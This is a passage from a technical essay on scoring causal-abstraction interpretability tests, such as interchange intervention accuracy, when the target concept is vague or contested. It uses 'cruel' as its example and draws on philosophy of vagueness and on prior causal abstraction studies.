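A degree variable is useful only if the network's answers can show degrees. If the network answers only "yes" or "no" to a single question, the high-level model has to apply a threshold to the scale to produce its answer, and it then makes the same predictions as a two-valued model. The network therefore needs to give ratings. The question is either "How cruel is this, from 0 to 10?", with the predicted answer 10G, or "How free of cruelty is this, from 0 to 10?", with the predicted answer 10(1 − G).

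For example, the base could be 24 minutes with the second question, and the source 84 minutes with the first. Without a swap, the network should answer 8 to the base and 7 to the source. Swapping in G = 0.7 from the source should change the base's answer to 3. If the network answers 7, the swap has moved the source's finished answer, and if it answers 8, the swap has had no effect.

Few networks would hit 3 exactly, so the natural score is the average distance between answer and prediction. With all ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the same notation as for IIA, this is

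$$\text{mean gap} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D}\big|\,N(b\leftarrow s)-H(b\leftarrow s)\,\big|$$

A small gap can look like a better result than it is. If all durations occur equally often as base and as source, a swap that does nothing has a mean gap of about 0.34 on a network that otherwise follows G. A network that always answers 5 has a smaller mean gap, about 0.25, even though it doesn't distinguish between punishments.

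The mean gap also assumes that the size of a difference on the scale is meaningful. If the researcher can say only which of two punishments is crueller, G² orders them as well as G does, but it lowers the value for 84 minutes from 0.7 to 0.49. A fairer score for such an ordered scale is the share of swaps that move the rating in the right direction. Liga and colleagues' annotators agreed far more about the direction of a difference than about its size, which is a reason to prefer this directional score for moral concepts.

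With a third value, the network may answer "yes", "no" or "unclear", and IIA works as before because each answer either matches the prediction or does not. But the reversed question can reveal a stored answer only if the two wordings get opposite answers. If it is unclear whether an act is cruel, it is also unclear whether it is free of cruelty. Both hypotheses then predict "unclear", so the reversed question cannot distinguish them in exactly the cases that the third value was meant to cover. The same problem arises on the scale, where the two predictions differ by 10|1 − 2G| points, which is zero at G = 0.5.

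Other questions can test whether the source supplies the variable's value or a stored answer. If the base asks "Is it clear whether this is cruel?", a source with the value "unclear" should produce "no", while a stored answer would still be "unclear". For ratings, the base can ask for a number from 0 to 20. A 60-minute source should then produce 10 if it supplies the value, and 5 if it supplies the stored answer.

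A probability is a prediction of how often the network will answer "yes". After a swap from the 60-minute source, the network should answer "yes" half of the time, which a single answer can't confirm or refute. Researchers can repeat the run, or they can compare the prediction directly with the probability that a language model's output layer assigns to "yes" as the next word. They should make this comparison separately for each phrasing of a question, because a network that assigns "yes" a probability of 1 for half of the phrasings and 0 for the rest would average 0.5 without assigning 0.5 to any of them.

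### The edges of "unclear"

The three-valued variable replaces one jump with two. A punishment lasting 39 minutes counts as clearly not cruel and one lasting 40 as unclear, although the extra minute matters no more here than it did at 60. Adding a fourth and a fifth value for cases on the edge of "unclear" would produce four jumps. Philosophers call the existence of such borderline cases of "borderline" higher-order vagueness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of twilight, which lies between day and night, though nobody can say when it begins.

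Some philosophers, including Wright, think that higher-order vagueness is an illusion. Diana Raffman treats the fact that people never talk about borderline borderline cases as evidence for this view. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that people avoid repeating "borderline" because it is confusing, but that the repeated phrase still makes sense. They add that "borderline" produces its own sorites paradox. If making someone stand for sixty minutes is a borderline case of cruelty, and one minute less never turns a borderline case into a clear one, then not making them stand at all is also a borderline case of cruelty.

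A related dispute, over whether calling a case borderline is always optional, matters more for scoring. Raffman reports that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, which suggests that it is. If so, a network that answers "yes" at 60 minutes has made no mistake, and a test that requires "unclear" marks it down unfairly. The opposing argument is that a pupil who recognises no borderline cases of "noonish" has not learned the word, since it does not mean a precise interval such as "within ten minutes of noon". If "cruel" is like "noonish", the network's "yes" is a mistake. A cautious researcher could accept either "yes" or "unclear" for these sources, but that would make the test easier to pass.

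A continuous scale has more sharp boundaries than a scale with only a few values. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury objects that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it". The encyclopedia's entry suggests the reply that a straight line and a triangle are both bad models of a circle, but polygons with enough sides come close. In the series, the jump between neighboring values shrinks from 1 with two values to 1/2 with three and 1/120 with 121. This reply is good enough for predicting a network's answers, but it gives no reason to believe that an hour in the corner is cruel to degree 0.500 and 61 minutes to degree 0.508.

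### Three meanings of 0.5

Suppose ten annotators answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an hour in the corner is cruel, and five say "yes". The resulting 0.5 could mean at least three things.

| Meaning of 0.5 | If the researcher asks again | If the researcher asks how sure they are |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the annotators think it is cruel | Everyone repeats their answer | Everyone is sure |
| Each annotator is unsure whether it is cruel | Some answers change | Nobody is sure |
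| It is cruel to degree one half | Some answers change, because neither fits | Everyone may be sure that it is "half cruel" |

If a dataset has only one yes-or-no answer per person, researchers have to guess whether the variable should have degrees, several values or probabilities. They can distinguish these using repeated questions, confidence ratings and a "sort of" option.

Égré and Spector (2024), in *Explaining vague language*, accept that answers about borderline cases vary between speakers and within one speaker, but deny that varying use is enough to make a word vague. If somebody calls squares "rectangles" half the time and "rhombuses" the other half, a square is still a clear case of both. Annotators who must choose one label from a list can likewise produce a 0.5 for a clear case. If five choose "cruel" for the hour in the corner and five choose "humiliating", all ten may think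 it is both.

An annotator can also be unsure for two different reasons. They may not know a relevant fact, such as whether the child had a sprained ankle, or they may know every relevant fact and still hesitate. The philosopher Stephen Schiffer argues that these are different kinds of partial belief. Suppose Donald is a borderline case of both "old" and "bald", and we are half confident of each. If these were unrelated facts we didn't know, our confidence that both were true should be 0.25. Schiffer thinks we should be as confident that Donald is old and bald as that he is old, which is 0.5. His account gets complicated when the two kinds mix, because adding "and has an even number of hairs" should lower our confidence. A researcher could test a network for the same difference by setting its values for "cruel" and "unfair" to 0.5 each, then asking whether an act is both.

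"Cruel to degree one half" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the sentence "This is cruel" is half true, or that the act is half as cruel as the worst act on the scale. Two hours and four hours in the corner may both be clearly cruel, which would make the sentence fully true of each, even though four hours is crueller. On a severity scale that ends at four hours, two hours might get 0.5 without being a borderline case.

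Kenneweg and colleagues rescaled ratings for words like "recently" to run from 0 to 1. They treated each result as the probability that the word applied, assuming it had a sharp but unknown boundary. In fuzzy set theory, where things belong to a set to a degree, the same ratings could serve as degrees of membership, and the ratings alone give no basis for choosing between the two interpretations.

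### Soft labels and the four acts

A soft label records the distribution of annotators' answers instead of the majority answer. The four acts in the example have soft labels of 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which are the shares of annotators who answered "cruel". No annotator is unsure in this example, so 0.5 means only that the annotators are evenly split.

Suppose the soft label is the value of the high-level variable and a swap moves the network's own value perfectly. A network that outputs "yes" with probability 0.5 for the hens and the taunt, and matches the labels for the cat and the plants, has a mean gap of 0. A network that follows the intent conception has the values 1, 0, 1 and 0, so its mean gap is (0 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0)/4 = 0.25. The mean gap is also 0.25 for a network that follows the outcome conception. The soft label therefore gives a better score to a position that no annotator holds than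 to either of the two positions the annotators are divided between.

Part of this comes from averaging the annotators before comparing them with the network. Kenneweg and colleagues instead measured their model's distance from every single rating. In the example, the undecided network is 0.25 away from each annotator. The intent network's distance also averages 0.25, but the separate distances show that it matches five annotators exactly and is 0.5 away from the other five. This tie depends on the choice of distance. With squared distances, the undecided network again does better, averaging 0.125 against the intent network's 0.25.

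A better defence of the soft label takes it literally, as the share of people who would call an act cruel. That share is a legitimate variable, and a language model that has learned from many people's writing might well compute it. On this reading, the undecided network is right about the hens. But the test is then about public opinion on cruelty. The share has an exact value for every act, and somebody who knew all these values might still have no view about which acts are cruel.

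### Degrees of truth and penumbral connections

A degree theory of truth provides the third meaning of 0.5 with a logic. Some sentences are neither wholly true nor wholly false, but truer than the false ones and less true than the true ones. The philosopher Nicholas Smith argues that no theory of vagueness without such degrees can be correct. If v(A) is the degree of truth of A, the usual rules are

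$$v(\neg A)=1-v(A),\qquad v(A\wedge B)=\min\{v(A),v(B)\},\qquad v(A\vee B)=\max\{v(A),v(B)\}$$

If every value is 0 or 1, these rules agree with classical logic.

The theory has an appealing answer to the sorites paradox. A common rule gives "if A, then B" the value 1 unless B is less true than A, in which case the value is 1 minus the difference. "If 120 minutes are cruel, so are 119" then has the value 119/120, and so does every later step down to 0 minutes. Each step is almost true, but the small losses add up to 1 over 120 steps. The answer is less appealing if we state the step with "and". Everyone wants to deny the sentence "59 minutes are not cruel and 60 minutes are". The minimum rule gives that sentence the value min(0.508, 0.5) = 0.5, so its denial is only half true. Holliday (2024) discusses this version in *Vagueness and the Connectives* and points out that having clear cases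 at both ends and no sharp cut-off between them is inconsistent even in intuitionistic logic, which is weaker than classical logic.

The best-known objection to degrees is in Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). Suppose a blob is on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because nothing can be both, but "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is as indefinite as "The blob is pink". Both sentences join two indefinite parts with "and", yet one is false and the other indefinite, so the values of the parts cannot determine the value of the whole. Fine calls such logical relations between indefinite sentences penumbral connections. In this example, shifting the boundary of "red" also shifts the boundary of "pink".

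The minimum rule does not account for these connections. If an hour in the corner is cruel to degree 0.5, "It is cruel and it is not cruel" is also half true, although it looks like a contradiction. "An hour is cruel but an hour and a half is not" gets min(0.5, 0.25) = 0.25, although nobody who thought an hour cruel would excuse a longer punishment of the same kind. Adding the two values and subtracting 1, with a minimum of 0, correctly makes both sentences false, but it also makes "It is cruel and it is cruel" false. No rule that uses only the two values can get all of these right, because "A and A" and "A and not A" both start from 0.5 and 0.5.

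Fine's argument about logic also applies to causal models. Suppose the high-level model has one degree for each of two acts, and the question is "Is the first act cruel and the second not?". The first act is making a child stand in the corner for an hour, and the second is the same punishment for another child in the same circumstances. Both have the value 0.5, and the answer should be "no". Now replace the second act with a coach's long shouting at a player, also with the value 0.5. The answer should become "unclear", but the model predicts no change because both values are the same as before. This is another failed merge, because a degree lumps together acts that are borderline for different reasons, and questions about two acts can depend on those reasons. Fine's remedy is supervaluationism, which uses all the ways of making a vague word precise instead of assigning it a degree.

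Degree theorists dispute this objection. Smith (2017), in *Undead argument*, traces it from Fine and Hans Kamp in the 1970s to the present and maintains that others have rebutted it several times. He describes it as the claim that fuzzy theories conflict with the ordinary use of compound sentences about borderline cases. Ordinary use is less tidy than Fine's examples suggest. Égré and Spector, citing experimental work by David Ripley and by Sam Alxatib and Jeff Pelletier, observe that a speaker may apply both "tall" and "not tall" to a borderline man, even on the same occasion. If people mean it when they say that a man is and isn't tall, it is not absurd to call the statement half true. This helps degree theorists with contradictions, but not with the example of the longer punishment that is supposedly less cruel than the shorter one.

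Degree theories also have difficulty with hedging. Someone who would not call a man tall, and would not call him average either, may still be willing to say that he is tall or of average height. Under the maximum rule, the combined claim is no truer than the truer of its two parts, so a degree theorist needs another explanation for why it is easier to assert.

A researcher can avoid much of this by asking about one act at a time, because the predictions then don't depend on the rules for "and" and "or". Compound questions are still worth adding as a separate test. If the network answers "no" to "Is this both cruel and free of cruelty?" after every swap, the minimum rule is wrong for that network, although the degree may still be the right variable for simple questions. The network may also be responding only to the contradictory wording.

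### Restaurant reviews with an "unknown" value

Researchers have already used a three-valued variable with human labels, though not for a moral concept. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) introduced a dataset for measuring how much a concept affects a classifier's output. Starting with 2,299 restaurant reviews, crowdworkers wrote versions that changed one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) and kept everything else the same, which produced 15,089 texts. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" might become "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". Five people labelled each aspect as positive, negative or "can't tell", and five rated each review from one to five stars.

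Abraham and colleagues use the third value, "unknown", for aspects that a review does not mention, rather than for borderline cases. The dataset has no label for food that is neither good nor bad. For the review "The food was average, but the service was terrible", three annotators labelled the food negative, one positive and one unknown, so the majority label is negative.

An aspect gets a label if at least three of the five annotators chose it. Only 667 of 46,653 aspect labels (1.4%) lacked this majority, compared with 12% of the star ratings, which had more options. If any version of a review lacked a majority label, Abraham and colleagues put all its versions in the training set, so that it would be clear how to evaluate the rest. Their test therefore covers only cases where most annotators agreed, even though the aspect labels have a third value. They released every annotator's answer,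 so others can build soft labels.

The label "unknown" had an effect about midway between those of "negative" and "positive", although it does not mean "middling". When the food changed from negative to unknown, a BERT classifier's predicted rating rose by 1.00 star on average. A change from unknown to positive added 0.82, and a direct change from negative to positive added 1.90. Not mentioning the food thus had roughly the effect one would expect of mediocre food. The same could happen when a description of a punishment leaves out how long it lasted. A value whose effects fall halfway between those of "cruel" and "not cruel" may represent missing information, which is a fourth meaning of 0.5.

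To score explanation methods, Abraham and colleagues compared the predicted and actual changes in the classifier's output probabilities. They used one distance for the direction of the change, one for its size and one for both. By these measures, most of the methods they tested did no better than a simple baseline that looks up another review with the desired labels. A researcher whose scale is only ordered could compare the direction of changes and ignore their size.

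Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, later used the dataset to train networks with interchange interventions. They copied a classifier and reserved part of the copy's hidden state for each aspect. To make the food "unknown" in a base review, they replaced the food part of its hidden state with the food part from any source review that does not mention food. They then trained the copy to match the original classifier's star probabilities for the base review rewritten to make the food unknown. With human-written edits, the error for BERT on the combined distance was 0.45, compared with 0.74 for the best earlier method, though the earlier methods had not learned from edited reviews. The result shows that training can make a network use a three-valued variable in a chosen place, but it is not evidence that ordinary networks do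 so.

Wu and colleagues treated the three labels as separate categories with no order, which suits "unknown" because it means "not mentioned". A researcher who wants a scale has to decide where "unknown" belongs on it. If negative is −1, unknown is 0 and positive is 1, the five labels for the average food have a mean of −0.4. If the "unknown" label is left out, the mean is −0.5.

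## A simple variable with a graded score

A researcher who does not want to decide where "unknown" or "half cruel" belongs on a scale can keep the variable simple, with C again 1 or 0 for every act, and accept a score below 100% to allow for the inexactness. The hens and the taunt stay in the test, with the values that the researcher's preferred conception gives them.

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) argue in *Approximate Causal Abstraction* that high-level models in science are generally only approximate. The ideal gas law, for example, is inaccurate for real gases but extremely useful for understanding and controlling them. Their main example is a climate model that replaces wind speeds and sea temperatures on a grid of the equatorial Pacific with one variable for wind and one for temperature. Its predictions are only roughly right, but they still indicate what a change in the wind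 would do. If a rough fit is acceptable there, a few misses on disputed acts are no particular problem for a model of cruelty.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* that complex networks rarely reach an IIA of 100%. They argue that a higher score still makes people more justified in reasoning with the simple causal model instead of the network.

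A simple variable also keeps arbitrary numbers out of the causal model. With a graded variable, a researcher who prefers G to G² has to build that preference into every prediction. With a two-valued C, many of the comparable decisions affect only the scoring, so a reader who disagrees with them can recompute the score from the recorded answers.

### What goes into a score

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues call an inexact fit of this kind an approximate transformation. To measure it, a researcher has to choose

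1. a similarity function, which compares the network's state after an intervention, translated into high-level terms, with the high-level model's state after the corresponding intervention,
2. a probability distribution over interventions, which determines how much each one counts, and
3. a statistic, such as the mean, which turns the separate comparisons into one number.

If τ translates states, ω translates interventions, and Nᵢ is the network's state after intervention i, the score is

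$$\mathbb{S}_{i\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(N_i),\,H_{\omega(i)}\big)\Big]$$

IIA is the special case where Sim is 1 for equal outputs and 0 otherwise, and the statistic is the mean. The mean gap uses the absolute difference between outputs instead.

An example in *Causal Abstraction* also shows that a mean error can be far from every individual error. It compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. For 12 + 34, both are 6. For 17 + 25, the last digit of the sum is 2, but the last digits add up to 12, so the error is 10. Since 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits carry, the mean error is 4.5, although each error is either 0 or 10.

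### Average and worst-case distance

Beckers and colleagues begin with a stricter measure, the largest distance over all interventions and all inputs. In the notation of the mean gap, this is

$$\text{worst gap}=\max_{(b,s)\in D}\big|\,N(b\leftarrow s)-H(b\leftarrow s)\,\big|$$

A model with a worst gap of 0.1 is never off by more than 0.1, which is a much stronger guarantee than a mean gap of 0.1. But a single odd case can determine the worst gap. In the digits example, it would be 10 even if only one sum in a million involved a carry.

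Beckers and colleagues extend the measure to probabilistic causal models, which assign a probability to each setting of the inputs. One version averages over the inputs but still uses the error from the worst intervention. Another gives the probability that the error is at least β, for researchers concerned only with serious errors. A third also averages over the different ways of carrying out an intervention. Setting a room to 70°F could mean superheating one corner and freezing the rest, but a heater with a fan makes this very unlikely, so it gets little weight. They remark that the point of an abstraction is often to exclude such rare boundary cases.

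Borderline cases of cruelty are harder to exclude, because they may be common and are often the cases people want to know about. Beckers and colleagues did not discuss moral concepts, but we can apply their measures to the child who has to stand in the corner. Suppose a network rates n minutes as cruel to degree G = n/120, and a swap transfers G perfectly from source to base. The high-level model has a two-valued variable C with its boundary at 60 minutes, so it predicts a rating of either 0 or 10. If we rescale ratings to run from 0 to 1, then for a source of n minutes the prediction is off by n/120 when n is below 60 and by 1 − n/120 otherwise, whatever the base.

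| Measure | Result | Sources that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean miss, all 121 durations | 0.25 | All, but the middle counts most |
| Largest miss | 0.50 | 60 minutes alone |
| Share of misses of at least 0.4 | 21% | 48 to 72 minutes |
| Mean miss, clear cases only | 0.08 | 0 to 20 and 100 to 120 minutes |
| Mean miss, middle cases only | 0.46 | 50 to 70 minutes |

The network and the causal model are the same in every row. The similarity function matters as much as the distribution and the statistic. If the researcher checks only whether a rating is on the wrong side of 5, this model has no misses. Beckers and colleagues leave the choice of distance open because two researchers who use the same data may care about different errors.

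### Right on every input, 81.25% under swaps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues illustrate partial fit with a tiny network that computes "p and q". It has two hidden units and outputs "true" if their values add up to more than 1.

| Input (p, q) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true, true | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.05 | true |
| true, false | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | false |
| false, true | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.55 | false |
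| false, false | 0 | 0 | 0 | false |

All four answers are right. The hypothesis is that unit 1 carries p and unit 2 carries q. Suppose the base input is (false, true), the source input is (true, true), and we replace unit 1's base value with its source value. The high-level model now has p and q both true, so it predicts "true". The network's units add up to 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00, which is not more than 1, so its answer is "false".

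Four bases, four sources and two units give 32 swaps. Six of them fail, so IIA is 26/32, or 81.25%. This score makes the fit look better than it is, because all six failures are among the eight swaps where the model predicts "true". The network gets only two of those eight right, and in both the base and source are (true, true), so the swap changes nothing. A network that always answered "false" would score 24/32, or 75%. Giving the "true" and "false" predictions equal total weight would lower the score to 62.5%.

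In another respect the score is too harsh, because the sum in each failed swap is 0.95 or 1.00, just below the level at which the network outputs "true". Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained the network on a single interchange intervention, which raised its two largest input weights from 0.45 and 0.50 to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly changed the output weights and the threshold. IIA rose to 100%, and the outputs for the four ordinary inputs stayed the same.

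Near misses like these affect any score that counts only matches. A theorem in *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on simplifying networks by replacing parts of them, puts a limit on the effect. Let m be the lead of the network's preferred answer over the runner-up after a swap, and let e be the largest difference between the network and the simplified model in their numerical scores for any answer. Then for every ε > 0,

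$$\Pr[\text{answers differ}]\;\le\;\Pr[m\le 2\varepsilon]+\Pr[e>\varepsilon]$$

An error of at most ε can lower the leading answer by ε and raise the runner-up by ε, so it can reverse only a lead of 2ε or less. If a network is nearly undecided about borderline acts, small inaccuracies will eliminate most of the matches on those acts. However, m measures how undecided the network is, not how vague the concept is. A network may have a large lead for "no" on the hens even though annotators are evenly split.

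### Three ways to score 75%

IIA measures how often a network and a causal model agree over a set of swaps, not how cruel an act is. An IIA of 75% therefore doesn't mean that the network's concept is three-quarters cruelty or that the disputed acts are cruel to some intermediate degree. The carry in two-digit addition has no borderline cases, yet it scored 65% in Llama-3.1 8B. Conversely, a network that stores cruelty on a fine scale can score 100% on a two-valued model if it only has to answer "yes" or "no" and its threshold is in the right place.

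The four acts show what an intermediate score can mean instead. Suppose the researcher tests the intent model, which has C = 1 for the cat and the taunt and C = 0 for the hens and the plants. It can score 75% in at least three ways:

- The network follows the intent conception except that it also counts the hens as cruel. Every swap with the hens as source fails.
- The network follows the intent conception exactly, but the researcher has found a poor alignment, and a quarter of the swaps fail at random.
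- The network has settled values for the cat and the plants but answers at random on the hens and the taunt, so half of the swaps from those two sources fail.

| Source act | Hens also cruel | Poor alignment | Random on disputed acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Torturing a cat for fun | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| 2. Keeping hens in battery cages | 0% | 75% | 50% |
| 3. A taunt its target never hears | 100% | 75% | 50% |
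| 4. Watering a neighbour's plants | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| All sources | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The overall score cannot distinguish these cases, which call for different responses. If the network counts the treatment of the hens as cruel, the intent model describes the network wrongly and needs changing. If the alignment is poor, the intent model may be right, and the researcher should search for a better alignment. Only the network that answers at random on the disputed acts resembles a speaker who finds them borderline, and even its randomness might come from sensitivity to irrelevant wording.

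Averaging over a few swaps per source is not enough to see the pattern. If each swap succeeds with probability 75%, all four swaps from one source succeed almost a third of the time. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends confidence intervals for such scores. One of them uses Hoeffding's inequality, which guarantees a half-width of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ if the number of independent swaps is

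$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

ε must be below 12.5 points to keep the intervals around 50% and 75% from overlapping. For all four source acts together at 95% confidence, this takes 163 swaps per act, with varied phrasings and bases. The formula assumes the researcher fixes the number of swaps in advance. A researcher who watches the score and stops when it looks good needs wider intervals, which Asiaee also provides.

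### A cutoff is a decision

*Causal Abstraction* lets the researcher choose a cutoff η above which a model counts as a good enough approximation. Geiger and colleagues note that safety may require a perfect fit for some inputs, while this matters less for others. A researcher could therefore require 100% on cases of torture and accept 80% on cases of battery cages. Choosing these numbers is partly a moral decision, because it determines which mistakes about cruelty to tolerate.

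A fixed cutoff also ignores what a worthless alignment would score. If a swap has no effect, the answer still matches the prediction whenever base and source have the same value of C. With a share p of cruel acts, this happens with probability

$$p^2+(1-p)^2$$

For the four acts, this gives the 50% found earlier, so 75% is clearly better. If only one act in ten is cruel, an inactive subspace scores 82%, so 75% is worse than an inactive subspace.

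Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, used such baselines to study how the language model Alpaca decides whether a price lies between two given limits. They compared four causal models. The best alignment for a model that checks only the lower limit reached an IIA of 90%, and the best for one that checks both limits reached 86%. A model that uses the midpoint of the range reached 70%, and one that treats the range as a single unit reached 72%. Random rotations scored about 50% for the two models that check limits and about 60% for the other two, because the answers were distributed differently. The 72% score is about halfway between its random baseline and 85%, the share of questions Alpaca itself answers correctly. Wu and colleagues judged both low-scoring models inaccurate.

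Changing the mix of clear and disputed cases can move a score past a cutoff even if the network stays the same. With a cutoff of 95%, the outcome model passes for a network that always follows the intent conception, as long as no more than 5% of the sources are disputed. It scored 98% on the earlier set of 100 acts, two of which were disputed. About 2,050 swaps would give that score an interval of plus or minus three points, enough to certify the outcome model at the 95% level. The certificate would be statistically sound, even though the network contradicts the outcome conception on every act where the two conceptions differ.

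Asiaee accounts for this by treating a score as an average over stated distributions of inputs and interventions, so changing either distribution changes the claim. Here, the outcome model fits at least 95% of swaps among these 100 acts, but that does not support the claim that the network uses the outcome conception.

### Scores by stratum

A defender of the simple variable can answer much of this by reporting the score and size of each group of cases. The outcome model's result would then be 100% on the 98 agreed acts and 0% on the two disputed ones. Anyone who expects a different mix of cases can recompute the total by averaging the group scores, weighted by each group's size in that mix. A separate cutoff for each group also stops good results on easy cases from compensating for failures on hard ones.

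Wu and colleagues reported separate scores of this kind for their model with both limits. Its best IIA was 88% on questions that Alpaca answers correctly and 71% on questions it gets wrong. Scores across layers and word positions followed a similar pattern in both groups, and the scores for wrong answers had a correlation of 0.84 with those from the main experiment. The researchers took this similarity, which a single score over all questions would not have shown, as a sign that Alpaca uses the same mechanism when it fails.

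Disputed acts may be too rare to get a reliable score of their own. Asiaee's method lets a researcher sample them more often without changing the overall claim. If 2% of the acts are disputed, the researcher can draw half of the swaps as usual and use only disputed acts as the source for the other half. Out of 1,000 swaps, about 510 then have a disputed source, instead of 20. In the overall average, each of these gets a weight of about 1/25 and every other swap gets a weight of 2, which restores the original mix.

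Researchers should report the size of each stratum even when its score is perfect, because a check with nothing to test cannot fail. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) describes a benchmark with a check on low-level variables outside the abstraction. Most of the simulated systems have no such variables, so the check has nothing to test in them, and the scores with and without it differ only by sampling noise.

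The usual division into agreed and disputed acts may be too coarse. The network that also counts the hens as cruel scores 100% on the agreed acts and 50% on the disputed ones, because it gets the hens wrong and the taunt right. The network that answers at random on both disputed acts gets the same two scores. To tell the networks apart, the researcher has to score the hens and the taunt separately.

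*Bucketing the Good Apples* gives a method for finding such groups from the swaps themselves. It links two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions, then looks for a large group in which at least 98% of the possible links exist. In one experiment, a network computed "(A and B) or C", and an alignment for the final answer had an IIA of about 78%. The inputs fell into two groups, and swaps worked well within each group but badly between them. In one group, "A and B" was always false, so the answer depended only on C. In the other, "A and B" was always true.

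The method would group the cat, the taunt and the plants and leave out the hens if it were applied to the network that counts the hens as cruel. With the poor alignment, only about 56% of the links between different acts would exist, so no large group would form. If the method did leave out the hens, the researcher would still have to explain why. In the experiment with "(A and B) or C", one classifier predicted an input's group from the truth values of A, B and C, which the researchers had supplied. The corresponding features for the hens are intended and actual suffering, but a researcher who has written down only the intent conception has no variable for actual suffering.

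## A separate causal model for each conception

A researcher who suspects that the network's output depends on actual suffering can write down the outcome conception as well as the intent conception. The researcher then builds a separate high-level causal model for each conception and tests all the models on the same network.

The best argument for using a separate causal model for each conception is that researchers don't have to settle whether battery cages are cruel before the experiment. They only have to test which of the rival answers the network uses in its computation. Every model still has a two-valued C and makes definite predictions, so the experiment can show that it is wrong. Disputed acts also become the most useful test cases, because the rival models make different predictions only when the source is a disputed act.

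The table shows this for four conceptions that use only intended and actual suffering. Both networks follow their conception perfectly, and the swaps transfer only C.

| High-level model | C for cat, hens, taunt, plants | IIA, intent network | IIA, outcome network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 100% | 50% |
| Outcome | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 50% | 100% |
| Both required | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 75% | 75% |
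| Either is enough | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 75% | 75% |

A researcher who had tested only "both required" would have found 75% for both networks, and might have blamed a poor alignment.

### One concept or several

Calling these four models conceptions of cruelty assumes that they are about the same thing. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, discusses when people who use a word differently really disagree. He imagines a sport like skittles in which every team bowls at the same objects, but one relies on speed, another on direction and another on spin. There are no points and no judges. The champions are whoever plays the game best, and each team's supporters claim the title for their own side and try to win over the others. Gallie lists seven conditions for a concept of this kind:

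1. It is appraisive, which means that it credits something with a valued achievement.
2. The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
3. People can describe it in rival ways that rank the parts differently.
4. It is open, because it changes with circumstances in ways that nobody can predict.
5. Each party knows that others contest its use, has some appreciation of their criteria, and defends its own use against theirs.
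6. All the rival uses derive from an original exemplar whose authority every party accepts.
7. It is plausible that the competition between them helps to sustain or develop what was good about the exemplar.

His real examples are art, democracy, social justice and living by a religion, and he admits that none of them fits perfectly. He finds only two rival descriptions of social justice, one based on merit and the other on co-operation and providing a decent life for everyone who takes part. The two people who divided 100 euros, one by hours worked and the other equally, disagree in a similar way.

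Cruelty fits less well because it is not an achievement. We can instead apply the conditions to its opposite, humane treatment, which people value and which involves both motives and consequences. The fifth condition may still fail for annotators, who often work alone when labeling acts and may not know that others disagree with them.

One objection is that the parties may be using different concepts. One team may be trying to bowl fast and another to bowl straight, and they think they are competing only because both call their aim "playing best". Gallie concedes that his first five conditions don't rule this out, so he adds the last two. If every team developed its style by imitating and adapting the play of the same admired team, they are all trying to continue the same thing, even though they emphasise different features. For cruelty, the exemplar could be the torture of the cat, with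 the intent party emphasising what the torturer wanted and the outcome party what the cat went through.

The parties can agree about the cat without sharing a concept, just as "heavy" and "expensive" both apply to a gold bar but are not rival conceptions of anything. Gallie requires that people derived their uses from the exemplar, and interchange interventions on a network cannot establish that historical fact. The causal models and their scores are the same whether the parties have two conceptions of cruelty or two concepts with the same name, so the distinction changes only the description of the result.

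Contested concepts are also open to revision, which makes them harder to model. A causal model of the intent conception predicts a verdict on every future act, but Gallie holds that someone's proper use of a contested concept in one situation is no sure guide to their next use. For example, a person who judges cruelty by intent might learn how battery hens live and begin to count indifference to suffering as a kind of intent. Gallie argues that such changes can be rational, because an argument can have force even for people it fails to convert, and can justify someone who was already wavering in changing sides. A causal model therefore represents a conception at one time, and the people who held it may later reject the model's predictions.

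### Predictions on which every admissible model agrees

Supervaluationism replaces degrees of truth with precisifications, which are ways of making a vague word completely precise. A precisification is admissible if it respects the word's clear cases and its logical connections to other words. According to Fine, a vague sentence is true if it is true on every admissible precisification, false if it is false on all of them, and otherwise neither.

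Fine illustrates vagueness with an invented word, "nice", which applies to numbers above 15 and does not apply to numbers below 13. Nothing else fixes its meaning. "20 is nice" is true on every precisification, while "14 is nice" is true on some and false on others. But "14 is nice or 14 is not nice" is true on every precisification, although neither half is.

This also gives the right result for the child in the corner, where degrees of truth failed. On any admissible precisification that makes an hour cruel, an hour and a half is cruel too, so "An hour is cruel but an hour and a half is not" is simply false. However, every precisification puts the boundary at some minute, so the theory has the odd consequence that it is true that one particular minute makes the punishment cruel, although there is no minute of which this is true. Fine has since proposed a different approach. Holliday explains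 that it depends on rejecting the law of excluded middle, the principle that every sentence of the form "A or not A" is true.

A researcher can treat rival conceptions the way Fine treated vague words. A prediction is firm if all admissible models make it, and indeterminate otherwise. A swap overwrites the base's value of C, so only the source determines whether a prediction is firm. With the intent and outcome models, predictions are firm for the 8 of 16 pairs whose source is the cat or the plants, and indeterminate for the 8 whose source is the hens or the taunt. Filtering out the disputed acts left only four pairs, because it also removed the hens and the taunt as bases.

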